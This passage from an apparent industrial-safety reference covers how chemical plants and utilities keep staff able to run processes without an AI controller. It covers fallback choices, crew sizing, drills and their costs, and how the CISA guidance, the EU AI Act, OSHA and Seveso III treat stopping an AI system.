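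No public account describes Fable 5 or Mythos 5 being connected to a plant's valves, and Yokogawa's AI runs inside the plant's own controllers, where a distant supplier can't so easily withdraw it. The risk is greater for a plant that relies on a remote language model to choose its set-points. Losing the model for 19 days would cost the example plant $456,000 under fallback control, or $912,000 under manual control. Perez cites a news report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, which is long enough for a controller to lower the set-point from 98 to 94 if someone tells the plant.

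### Isn't this just ordinary reliance on technology?

A modern plant can't run without electricity or its distributed control system, and few people consider that an unacceptable safety risk. Companies install backup power and keep spare parts. Much reliance on AI controllers is similar. If a company has good reason to trust its controller and can replace a broken unit with an identical spare, being unable to run without it is mainly a commercial risk.

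Dependence on an AI controller becomes a safety problem when staff have reason to distrust it and nothing else can run the plant. They then have to leave the controller in charge or stop the process. If stopping is safe and cheap, the company loses some money. But if stopping would leave a city without water, either choice could harm people.

This can happen with conventional technology too, since a control system can have a hidden software fault, and attackers can tamper with it. But a power cut is obvious, and an engineer who distrusts a PID loop can inspect its three settings and compare its output with the formula. With a learned controller, testing may take weeks to show whether an odd valve move was a mistake, and an identical spare is no use in the meantime because it would be equally suspect.

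Staff may become suspicious of the AI controller even when nothing at their own plant has changed, including how much it depends on the controller. Suppose the vendor reports that the same controller has damaged equipment at another customer's site, and engineers raise their estimate of the probability of a fault from 0.1% to 5%. If a fault would cause $10 million of harm, the expected loss rises from $10,000 to $500,000. A plant that can switch to fallback control for a day at a cost of $24,000 should now do so, but a plant whose only alternative is a $600,000 stop should still leave the AI running.

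## What staffing and drills keep people able to take over?

If operators can run a plant by hand, the company can act on much weaker suspicions about its AI controller than if its only alternative is to shut the plant down. But the company has to build that ability before any suspicion arises, and keep paying for it while the AI works well.

There appears to be no published programme for keeping people able to take over from a plant's AI controller. The one below is this reference's own, and borrows from nuclear plants, airlines, electricity grids and the British chemical industry:

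1. For each unit, decide whether the fallback is hand-back, fallback control or plant shutdown.
2. Set the crew by what it takes to run the unit without the AI.
3. Qualify enough people on every shift.
4. Hold drills.
5. Record the results.
6. If a drill fails, restore back-off or staff until the crew can pass.

### Choosing the fallback

The choice of fallback determines what the company has to staff and practise:

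| Fallback | Where it suits | What the company has to keep ready |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-back | People can control the process and have time to react | Practised operators, a current procedure, working gauges and valves |
| Fallback control | A simpler controller has run the unit under its present conditions | Up-to-date tuning, regular tests of the switch, someone to supervise |
| Plant shutdown | Stopping is safe, and stocks will last longer than the stop | Practice in shutting down and, especially, starting up |

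A newer set of US nuclear regulations already ties staffing to how much a plant's safety depends on its operators. *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires companies to describe how they assign each safety function to people, automation or the physical design of the plant. If safety depends on operators' actions, the company must use human-factors analysis to show that its crew is sufficient in every mode of operation. Plants that can stay safe without such actions need only enough operators to monitor the reactor continuously and keep someone responsible for it at all times. In both cases, operators must be able to shut the reactor down immediately from where they work.

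These rules concern keeping a reactor safe, which is easier than keeping it in production. A chemical company would also need to make the choice for production, and make it for groups of units that share an AI system. Operators may be able to take over one column but not twelve at once.

The company also has to decide in advance when to use the fallback. The CISA guidance recommends setting performance and safety thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and including instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI in the plant's incident procedures. It also advises companies to specify in vendor contracts when AI features can be disabled, and to give the operator control over disabling them. Written instructions would have helped the operators at Yokkaichi who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI.

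### How many people does it take to run a unit by hand?

Operators on the Yokkaichi column used to adjust the valves about every 15 minutes, and each adjustment seems to have taken about a minute. If a plant had twelve similar columns and lost the AI on all of them, one operator would spend 12 minutes of every 15 adjusting valves, leaving three for alarms, phone calls and everything else. An operator who was out of practice and needed two minutes per adjustment would have 24 minutes of work every 15 minutes, so the plant would need at least two people, even though the second might look unnecessary on a normal night under the AI.

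*Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001) describes the UK Health and Safety Executive's method, the best-known tool for checking a plant's staffing. Assessors choose the worst incidents, based on both their consequences and the work they create, and follow eight decision trees to see whether the crew could cope. The trees test six principles, such as continuous supervision by skilled operators, few distractions, and helpers who can arrive in time. Assessors then use twelve "ladders" to grade organisational matters such as fatigue, training and the upkeep of procedures.

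One tree covers operators who leave the control room. Assessors compare the longest absence with the shortest time in which an incident could become unrecoverable, and ask how an alarm would reach the absent operator. In the example with a limit of 100 degrees, suppose an operator is sometimes away for ten minutes. With the set-point at 94, the operator would be back before a stuck cooling valve pushed the temperature to the limit, but with the set-point at 98, the operator would be back too late. Raising the set-point can therefore make a crew inadequate even if the company hasn't cut any staff.

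The method doesn't calculate a minimum crew, and a plant that fails the assessment can sometimes fix the problem without hiring. Brabazon and Conlin recommend assessing any staffing change beforehand, revising the plan until the rating is at least as good as before, and checking again within six months. HSE's *Human factors* page calls the method essential guidance for such assessments. The method was designed around hazardous incidents, so a company with an AI controller would have to add a scenario in which the AI stops and the plant keeps running for a week. The Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements* (2004), a guide to using the method, adds a ladder for automated plants, with separate questions for operators and managers. Separate questions seem wise, since the two groups may give different answers about who could run the unit by hand.

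There is little evidence on how many people are enough to take over. Brabazon and Conlin found it extremely difficult to tell from accident reports whether staffing had contributed, partly because investigators tend not to question the size of the crew. They also heard anecdotes of smaller teams having to shut a plant down after a trip, when a larger team would once have recovered it. A company that cuts its crew could, without noticing, change its fallback from operators taking over to shutting the plant down.

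In experiments at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland and a simulator laboratory in Halden, Norway, larger crews seemed more effective with conventional displays, because the extra person could help gather information and carry out tasks. With advanced displays that combined the information, an extra person made little difference. But computerised displays also increased workload, especially in smaller crews. If a plant's best summary screens are part of its AI system, operators may lose them along with the AI and need the extra person.

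In 1983, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set minimum numbers of licensed operators for every shift. A plant with one reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators while the reactor is running, and one of each while it is shut down. Managers can't go below these minimums, even if the automation has been working well.

A fixed minimum may also be wrong for a new design. Under the newer rules, companies can propose their own staffing levels, which the NRC assesses against the plant's design and the operators' workload. This should fit the crew to the plant more closely, but only if the workload estimate includes nights when the automation isn't working. The rules may change again, as the NRC proposed a broad rewrite in July 2026, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

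### Enough qualified people on every shift

Each shift also needs enough people who are qualified to run the unit by hand. If that takes two operators and only two on the shift are qualified, a single absence leaves too few. Suppose each qualified person is absent 10% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody covers. At least two will be present on 81% of shifts if the roster has two qualified people, 97% if it has three, and 99.6% if it has four.

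Qualifications also need an expiry date. At American nuclear plants, operators stay active only if they work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the job every quarter, according to eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*. Those who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning, including a full tour of the plant and shift handovers. All operators take an operating test every year and follow a requalification programme that restarts at least every 24 months.

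The same rules list 27 operations and malfunctions for operators to practise where they apply to the plant. Operators practise 12 of them every year, including start-up, shutdown and manual control of feedwater. They practise the other 15 every two years, including the failure of an automatic control system. The NRC may instead approve a programme that a company designs from its own analysis of the job.

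A regulator can encourage manual practice without knowing how much takes place, as happened with US airlines. Gan and Gan recount that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) noticed an increase in manual handling errors and in 2013 encouraged airlines to include hand-flying in normal flights and training. Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA was in a poor position to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Pilots must make three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type every 90 days, but this requirement doesn't measure how long they fly without the autopilot. The FAA's 2022 guidance on controlling the flight path again recommends manual practice but sets no number of hours.

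Electricity grid operators come closest to testing what happens when a system is withdrawn. Under EOP-008-2, a standard from the North American reliability body NERC, they need a plan for losing their main control centre and must be able to switch to a backup within two hours. Every year they test the switch and then run the grid from the backup for at least two continuous hours. This is closer to fallback control than to hand-back, because the backup centre also has computers. Two hours is long enough to find a missing password or a dead phone line, but not to show whether staff could manage with reduced facilities for more than two months, as the Ukrainian companies described earlier had to.

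| Sector | Recent practice required | Test |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | Operating test every year |
| US airlines | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | Regular proficiency checks |
| North American grid control centres | None specific to the backup centre | Changeover and at least two hours on the backup every year |
| UK chemical plants (HSE method) | No fixed figure; good practice is a monthly minimum for stand-in operators | Regular simulator or desktop exercises |

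None of these intervals is based on a measurement of how quickly control room operators lose skill, and the research on skill decay doesn't provide one. A plant could start with monthly drills and lengthen the interval only while the drill results stay good. Even an eight-hour drill every month adds up to only 24 hours a quarter, less than half the 56-hour minimum for nuclear operators. But nuclear operators can meet that minimum on ordinary shifts with the automation running, while a drill is all manual work.

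### Simulator or real plant?

A simulator lets people practise emergencies that would be too dangerous to stage on the real column. An instructor can stop the AI without warning at 98 degrees, freeze a sensor and jam the cooling valve, then let the crew try again if they overheat the simulated product. Stress narrows people's attention, and a review that Brabazon and Conlin cite suggests that repeated simulator training may be the best way to reduce such effects.

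A plant like Yokkaichi already has a simulator of its column, because engineers needed one to train the AI. Adapting it for operators should cost much less than building another, though the operators would need screens and controls like those in the control room. US rules for nuclear reactors require this similarity before a company can count simulator practice. But if the simulated valve responds faster than the real one, operators may learn the same mistake as the AI.

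Only a live drill shows whether the gauges work, the procedure is current and the valve turns, and how widely the real temperature fluctuates under manual control. The risk depends on the set-point. With practised operators and a set-point of 94 degrees, the temperature would spend no more time above the limit than with the AI at 98, but it would exceed the limit by more. Live drills are therefore better suited to a limit that protects product quality than to one that keeps a tube from bursting.

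| | Simulator | Real plant |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Good for rare faults, if the model is accurate | Real equipment, delays and colleagues, but usually no serious fault |
| Risk | None to the process; operators may learn the model's errors | A mistake can damage equipment or release product |
| Cost | Software, instructors and time off shift | Lost output as well as wages |

A sensible approach is to practice sudden failures on the simulator and steady manual running at the plant. The nuclear rules similarly let operators use a simulator for anything they don't do at the plant. When operators rehearse an emergency at the real control panel, they can talk through their actions without moving any controls. This tests whether they know the procedure, but not whether they can hold a temperature steady.

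Before a live drill, the supervisor needs a rule for ending it, such as handing control back to the AI if the temperature reaches 99 degrees and is still rising. The AI can wait in standby, ready for a bumpless transfer. During a real withdrawal the AI would not be available to take back control, which is one reason to use the simulator as well.

Operators could get some practice outside drills. An NRC study examined adaptive automation, which adjusts how much of the work is automated while the system is running, for example when an operator is overloaded. Researchers have discussed it as a promising way to limit the loss of manual skills. Such a system might give an operator one column to run when the workload is low and take it back when the workload rises. The operator would then get plenty of practice, but only in easy conditions.

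### What does a drill cost?

Suppose the plant has five crews, and each runs the process by hand for eight hours a month at 94 degrees instead of 98. If each degree is worth 1% of output, a crew produces 4% less while it drills. The five crews drill for 40 of the roughly 730 hours in a month, so the loss is

(40 / 730) × 4% = 0.22% of monthly output

At $500 an hour for each degree, that comes to $80,000 a month or $960,000 a year, before wages. The AI also takes 40 minutes to lower the set-point before each drill and another 40 minutes to raise it at the same rate afterward. This adds about $1,300 per drill, or $6,700 a month.

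Wages matter less here. An extra operator at an assumed $60 an hour would cost $2,400 a month. Wages could be a quite different share of the cost on a column like the one at Yokkaichi, where manual control mainly uses more steam.

Drills cost more as crews lose skill or the AI improves. The 40 hours of drills would cost $120,000 instead of $80,000 if crews were out of practice and had to run at 92 degrees. They would cost $100,000 if practised crews ran at 94 degrees but the AI could run at 99.

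A company could save most of this money by drilling when the plant has to run at 94 anyway, such as when demand is weak or the next unit is down for repairs. The crews would still practise controlling the temperature, but they would learn less about taking over when the plant is busy.

The company should also run the unit by hand for several days at least once. A three-day run costs $144,000, but it gives each of the five crews about 14 hours of practice, so it could replace most of two months' ordinary drills. Unlike an eight-hour run, it would also show whether night crews can cope, whether people can take their breaks, and who has to come in on a day off.

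### Measuring readiness

Without records, a company may know that it holds drills but not whether its crews are getting better or worse. The measures and warning levels below are this reference's own:

| Measure | How to count it | Warning level in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stable manual running | Minutes from the AI's release to the start of the first full hour with σ at 3 or less | More than 60 minutes |
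| Fluctuation by hand | Each crew's σ over the drill | Above 3.75 |
| Qualified people per shift | The lowest number on any shift that month | Fewer than one more than the unit needs |
| Days since the unit last ran without AI | Only runs of at least eight hours in normal production | More than 90 |

The third measure uses the lowest number on any shift because an average could hide a shift with none. The only justification for the 90-day period is that the airline rule uses it.

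The warning level for fluctuation allows for chance. If the plant takes a reading every 15 minutes, an eight-hour drill yields 32 readings. Treating them as independent, the uncertainty in σ (its standard error) is about

3 / √(2 × 32) = 0.375 degrees

A crew with a result of 3.4 degrees may therefore be no worse than one with a result of 3. A result above 3.75 is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is more than two standard errors over the target. Combining the five crews' results reduces the standard error to about 0.17 degrees, so the plant can detect a general decline sooner, but the combined figure can hide one weak crew.

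These measures don't cover how well operators can spot a fault. Gan and Gan propose testing this by mixing planted errors with sound cases and counting false alarms as well as misses, since someone who rejects everything will never miss an error. They calculate that 100 faulty and 100 sound cases give a usable score. That is far too many for a live plant, but operators could work through short simulator cases over several months, and the company could pool a crew's results.

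### When a crew fails

Suppose a crew's standard deviation (σ) in a drill is 4.4 degrees. To keep a margin of two standard deviations, the crew has to run at 91.2 degrees, so the instruction to run at 94 is too high for them. The company should correct the instruction the same day and retrain the crew. US nuclear plants have an accelerated requalification programme for operators whose evaluations show they need it.

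Until the crew passes, the plant needs other protection on that crew's shifts. It can add a qualified operator from another crew. It can also lower the AI's set-point from 98 to 96, which gives the crew more time if the AI fails. Lowering it costs $24,000 a day, while an extra eight-hour drill at 91.2 degrees costs about $27,000, so it is worth retraining the crew quickly.

This also gives managers a reason to declare that the crew passed. The person who judges the drill therefore shouldn't be responsible for production. The company should also set the pass mark beforehand, because after a bad drill it is easy to find reasons not to count it.

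### How drills mislead

Even an accurate drill record can mislead if the drills are too easy. The most obvious problem is advance notice. If operators know the drill is on Tuesday, they can read the procedure on Monday, and the maintenance team can free a seized handwheel. This work is useful, but the drill then shows how the plant performs after a day's preparation. Nuclear plants typically repeat training and tests over successive weeks for different crews, so crews tested later could hear what was in the test unless the plant varies it or keeps it confidential. The NRC inspects these programmes every two years and announces the inspections beforehand.

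An unannounced live drill could be dangerous if the crew is already dealing with a leak. The company could instead announce the month but not the day, and let the shift supervisor postpone it for safety reasons. The company should record each postponement so it can tell if supervisors are postponing every night drill.

Drills held in calm conditions also make operators look more prepared than they are. Office hours cover only about a quarter of the week, so a plant that drills only then learns little about how its operators would perform the rest of the time. Night operators may be less alert, particularly when an AI has left them with little to do. In one survey that Brabazon and Conlin cite, operators rated how well different activities kept them alert between 3:00 and 6:40 in the morning. Passively monitoring a stable system scored 22 out of 100, compared with 54 for splashing cold water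 on the face.

A drill may remove difficulties that operators normally face during the day. Another study in the same review found that interruptions and other features of a control room influenced performance more than shift work did. Operators also told researchers that they cope with demanding periods by passing tasks to colleagues or postponing them to the next shift. A crew can sensibly clear its other tasks before a planned drill, but it can't do so before a sudden failure.

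Drilling only the best crew can distort the results even more. Suppose the five crews have σ values of 2.8, 3.0, 3.2, 3.6 and 4.4 degrees. From the best crew's drills, the company will conclude that its operators can run the process at 94 degrees with room to spare. The temperature would exceed the limit about 1.6% of the time with that crew but 8.6% with the weakest, and the AI is just as likely to fail on the weakest crew's shift as on any other.

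A drill can also begin too late to test the hardest part. If the AI first lowers the set-point to 94, the crew takes over a calm process with its old back-off. This is a suitable test of a planned hand-back, but not of the AI crashing while the set-point is at 98. A company that has only drilled from 94 should record that it hasn't tested a sudden failure, and then test one in the simulator.

Finally, a crew may pass a drill on one unit while the AI runs the rest. In the plant with twelve columns, passing a drill on each column wouldn't show that the shift could take over all twelve at once.

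### Why companies cut drills, and when they may be right

A drill reduces this month's output, but its benefit may not appear for years. HSE notes that companies often give training too few resources and may not treat competence as something they have to maintain. It also warns that rare events may need more rigorous training than daily work. Managers also have personal reasons to cut drills, because everyone will know who approved a live drill that spoils a batch, but the manager who cut drills may have moved on by the time a crew can't take over five years later.

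Companies also don't bear all the harm from a failure. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation uses an automated checker to catch errors. If the organisation pays for all the harm, it keeps enough skill to catch 50% of errors when the checker first fails. If it pays for only 30% of the harm, it keeps less than a quarter as much skill and catches 23%. The figures are illustrative, but a chemical plant has the same incentive to keep less skill when its neighbours would breathe in a leak.

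Still, the monthly programme may cost more than it is worth. In the earlier example, staff suspect a 5% chance of a fault that would do $10 million of harm. If the plant's only alternative is to shut down, it leaves the AI running, because stopping would cost more than the expected loss of $500,000. If its crews can run the process by hand during a one-day check, the plant pays $48,000 instead and saves an expected $452,000, assuming the check finds any fault in time.

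| Live drills for each of five crews | Lost output a year | How often such a suspicion must arise for the drills to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | $960,000 | About twice a year |
| Quarterly | $320,000 | About every 17 months |
| Yearly | $80,000 | About every five and a half years |

Monthly drills would be hard to justify on these numbers unless the AI were very unreliable. Yearly drills look easier to justify, but the calculation assumes they keep operators good enough to take over, which nobody has measured. A reasonable compromise is to run live drills quarterly, with simulator sessions in between, and adjust the schedule as results come in.

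Good fallback control weakens the case for drills much further. If a simpler controller can take over in 19 cases out of 20, operators' manual skill matters only in the remaining case, and its average value falls from $452,000 to $22,600 per suspicion. Even yearly drills would then be worth their cost only if suspicions arose three or four times a year. Gan and Gan likewise accept that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it has another adequate check or can safely suspend the work.

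Testing a fallback controller is cheaper too. It costs $1,000 an hour in lost output instead of $2,000, and the plant has to test one controller instead of five crews. Eight hours of testing a month would cost $8,000, a tenth as much as the manual drills.

The main doubt is whether the fallback would be available when the AI isn't. If both depend on the same sensors, the fallback might fail in half the cases where staff suspect the AI, instead of one in 20. Manual skill would then be worth $226,000 each time staff suspected the AI, and yearly drills would pay for themselves if that happened about every three years. Operators would have the same bad sensor, but they could compare other readings or send someone to look at a local gauge.

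People also need some manual skill to supervise the fallback and restart the plant after a stop. A company with good fallback control might drop long manual runs but keep start-up practice and fault-finding on the simulator. If it later wants to bring the long runs back, it will need someone to teach the new operators, so it makes sense to continue the yearly drills until the fallback has worked reliably in real production.

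## Do current rules require that a plant can run without its AI?

In most industries, a company could probably cancel all its manual-operation drills without breaking any rule. Nuclear plants and grid control centres are among the exceptions. Several recent laws require that people can stop an AI system, and older safety laws require chemical companies to be able to stop the process. Only one major text recommends that companies be able to keep operating without the AI, and following it is voluntary.

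### The guidance that asks for a fallback

CISA and its partner agencies published their guidance on AI in industrial control systems on 3 December 2025. It recommends the fallbacks, thresholds and bypass instructions described in earlier sections, which would let a plant not only stop its AI but also keep running without it.

The agencies suggest countering the loss of manual skills by training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage readings or their own senses. This would help an operator whose temperature sensor has frozen, but it wouldn't teach anyone to hold the level in a distillation column by hand.

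They also expect human oversight to keep people trained for an emergency. That depends on what the overseer does. Someone who approves each valve move may stay in practice at judging valve moves, but the research on pilots and automation gives little reason to think that watching a screen does the same. The agencies do advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. An AI controller that runs for 35 days without an operator taking over is close to what they advise against, unless only watching counts as being in the loop.

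The guidance includes a worked example in which an imaginary company considers using AI to predict generator failures. The company will judge the project by whether downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and overall equipment effectiveness improves by 10%. The company sets no requirement for managing without the AI. This omission is reasonable for a system that only predicts failures, but a company that copied the example for an AI controller could approve the project without asking how to remove it.

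A more useful recommendation is to list every AI component and everything that relies on it. For instance, the list would show whether twelve columns share one AI system, and therefore how many columns a shift might have to take over at once.

CISA and its partners say the guidance imposes no requirements. It also sets no drill interval or crew size, so a company could follow it by writing a procedure and holding a training course, and still not know whether the night shift could run the plant without the AI.

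### What does the EU's stop button stop?

The EU AI Act is binding, and its most detailed duties apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's rule on human oversight, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, and decide not to use it in a given situation. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state".

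The AI is the system that has to halt. Perez points out that the Act doesn't define a safe state, which is a serious gap for a plant. Software can stop without any fault and leave two valves where they were while the liquid level in the column starts to drift. A careful provider could design the stop so that either a conventional control loop takes over or the safety system trips the plant. Both designs would presumably satisfy Article 14, but only the first keeps the plant running.

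Article 14 governs how the provider designs and supplies the AI. It doesn't cover the plant's other equipment or its staffing, which weakens any argument that the right not to use the AI implies a duty to have a fallback. The argument still has some force, because operators who can't run the plant any other way have no real choice about using the AI.

The Act also places duties on the company using the AI, which it calls the deployer. According to *EU AI Act Human Oversight*, a private explainer, Article 26(2) makes the deployer responsible for the competence, training, authority and support of the people who oversee the system. But they need competence in supervising the AI, which a person could have without ever having run the column by hand.

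Article 26(5) could give a company more reason to keep a fallback. As Perez explains, a deployer must suspend a high-risk system if the deployer has reason to consider that using it as instructed may present a risk. The duty has no explicit exception for plants where suspension would be expensive.

In an earlier example, a 5% chance of a fault didn't justify a $600,000 stop, so leaving the AI running was cheaper. If a 5% chance is enough to trigger Article 26(5), the company has to suspend the AI anyway, and without a fallback it has to stop the plant. A company with practised operators could comply for $48,000. The Act therefore gives companies a financial reason to keep a fallback, although it doesn't require one.

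The company itself decides whether it has reason to consider that there is a risk. Perez adds that the company has no independent way to find such risks and depends heavily on the provider's instructions. If stopping the plant would cost $600,000, a manager may well be harder to convince that the risk is real.

### Which plant controllers count as high-risk?

These duties will probably apply to few plant controllers. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. Evonik's chemical sites in Marl and Antwerp would not normally be covered, even if their AI operated the valves. A city's water treatment works could be covered, but only if its AI is a safety component.

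The Act's explanatory notes, called recitals, make that harder to establish. Recital 55 describes the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect people or equipment but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function, such as one that monitors water pressure. Read literally, this would exclude an AI controller that a waterworks couldn't run without. Recitals guide interpretation and aren't binding by themselves, but this one is hard to reconcile with using the Act against dependence.

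The EU narrowed its definition of a safety function in July 2026. Under recital 7 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for performance optimisation or automation don't qualify. A vendor that sells an AI controller as a way to save steam therefore has a good argument that the controller isn't high-risk.

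That argument may fail if losing the AI would be dangerous. Lexgo's *AI Act Reloaded*, a legal commentary, explains that the high-risk duties don't apply to optimisation systems as long as their failure doesn't create risks to health or safety. Euronews (2026) likewise reports that the heaviest obligations apply when a failure would create genuine health or safety risks.

On this reading, dependence could make a controller high-risk, the opposite of what recital 55 suggests. If the furnace with a limit of 100 degrees runs at 94 and has a well-tuned fallback ready, losing the AI should hurt nobody, but losing it could burst a tube if the furnace runs at 98 and no one can take over. The owner could reply that the separate safety system would shut the furnace down before a tube burst, and it is unclear how much weight a regulator would give that argument.

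AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, but under recital 7, merely working inside such a product isn't enough. The amendment also removed machinery from the Act and left it to the separate machinery regulation. According to Euronews, Siemens and ASML had lobbied hard for this, while the Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky considered it a warning sign.

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. It also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, 16 months later than originally planned, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until those dates, Article 14 doesn't require any plant's AI provider to fit a stop button.

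The European Union amendment also reduces companies' training duty. The original Act required them to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy, while the amendment only requires them to take measures to support it. AI literacy means understanding the AI, and an operator can have it without knowing how to run the process by hand.

### Does process-safety law reach the AI controller?

The main American rule is 29 CFR 1910.119, the process safety management standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It applies to processes with large amounts of hazardous chemicals, regardless of what controls them. A US column holding at least 10,000 pounds of butadiene would normally fall under it.

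The company must write procedures for every phase of operation, including temporary operation, emergency shutdown and restart. It must certify each year that the procedures are current and accurate, and give operators refresher training at least every three years. Before it changes its technology, equipment or procedures, except for like-for-like replacements, it must assess the effect on safety, then update the procedures and train the people affected.

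Installing an AI controller would almost certainly count as such a change. Retraining one is a less obvious case, and so is raising a set-point from 94 to 98 if 98 is within the company's documented limits. Either change could make the process much harder to run by hand without clearly triggering a review.

The annual certification should catch a manual procedure that still gives the old set-point. But the rule doesn't require a company to have a procedure for running the unit without its AI. If the AI fails, the instruction can be to shut the unit down. A manager might therefore find it easier to delete an outdated manual procedure than to correct it, and the certificate would still be valid.

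The refresher training is meant to make sure that operators understand and follow the current procedures, which a company could do in a classroom without a manual-operation drill. The interval between refreshers is also three years, while in the skill-decay research described earlier, people lost half the accuracy they had gained in training in six and a half months.

Operators may benefit more from the maintenance rules. Perez notes that OSHA's maintenance requirements include controls and emergency shutdown systems. They would probably cover many of the gauges and valves that a crew needs to run the plant by hand, but only if the plant still has them.

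The EU's Seveso III directive covers sites with large amounts of dangerous substances. Companies must have a safety management system that covers training, operating procedures and how changes are handled. At sites with the largest quantities, they must also review and test emergency plans at least every three years. These duties apply to plants run by an AI controller, but the emergency plans are for events such as fires and toxic releases, so testing them doesn't show whether staff can keep production going without the controller.

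Perez reports that national authorities must prohibit a site from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient. Process-safety law exists to protect people from explosions and leaks, so a plant that has stopped safely has met the law's purpose. This works for a rubber factory whose customers can wait, but not for a city that needs its waterworks to keep running.

California's refinery rule is clearer about who may stop the process. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, the state gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown for safety reasons, and gave the qualified operator in charge the authority to order one. A similar rule for AI controllers would let operators take the controller out of service without waiting for a manager's permission, but they would still need another way to run the plant.

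### What happens after the stop?

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three of those provide a way to stop an AI system in operation: the EU AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese one. None of the seven fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may resume. The survey leaves out rules for existing activities that have since adopted AI, so some industrial regulations may still require a fallback.

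The newer texts in his paper also focus on controlling the AI. In May 2026, a Chinese standards committee issued non-binding guidelines asking service providers to have emergency intervention mechanisms. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July, would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September covers controls and audits but doesn't mention halting an AI system.

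California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a developer to consider whether shutting down its AI could disrupt critical infrastructure. Dependence would have been a reason to hesitate before a shutdown, but the bill would not have stopped the infrastructure's owners from becoming more dependent, which would have made each later shutdown harder to justify.

Regulators can go further, as they have in railway law. In July 2013, an oil train was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, held by both hand brakes and air brakes. When a fire broke out in the lead locomotive, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. No other locomotive was running to supply the air brakes, and too few hand brakes had been set to hold the train on their own. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions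 killed 47 people.

The train depended on that locomotive to stay where it was, even though nobody needed it to move the train. Canadian and American regulators responded with orders on how to secure a train after it stops. An equivalent rule for AI controllers would require a company to show what will hold the process steady once the AI is off, and for how long.

The table compares the four main instruments on whether they require this.

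| Instrument | Binding? | Stop function | Fallback | Staffing | Drills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA guidance, December 2025 | No | Procedures to bypass the AI; contract terms for disabling it | Conventional automation or manual control | Training; no crew size | No interval |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Stop button; duty to suspend a risky system | Not required | Competent overseers with authority; no crew size | Not required |
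| OSHA 1910.119 | Yes, for covered chemical processes | Emergency shutdown of the process by qualified operators | Not required | Trained operators; no crew size | Refresher training at least every three years; no manual running |
| Seveso III | Yes, through national law | Authorities must prohibit operation if safety measures are seriously deficient | Not required | Training; no crew size | Emergency-plan tests at least every three years at the largest sites; no manual running |
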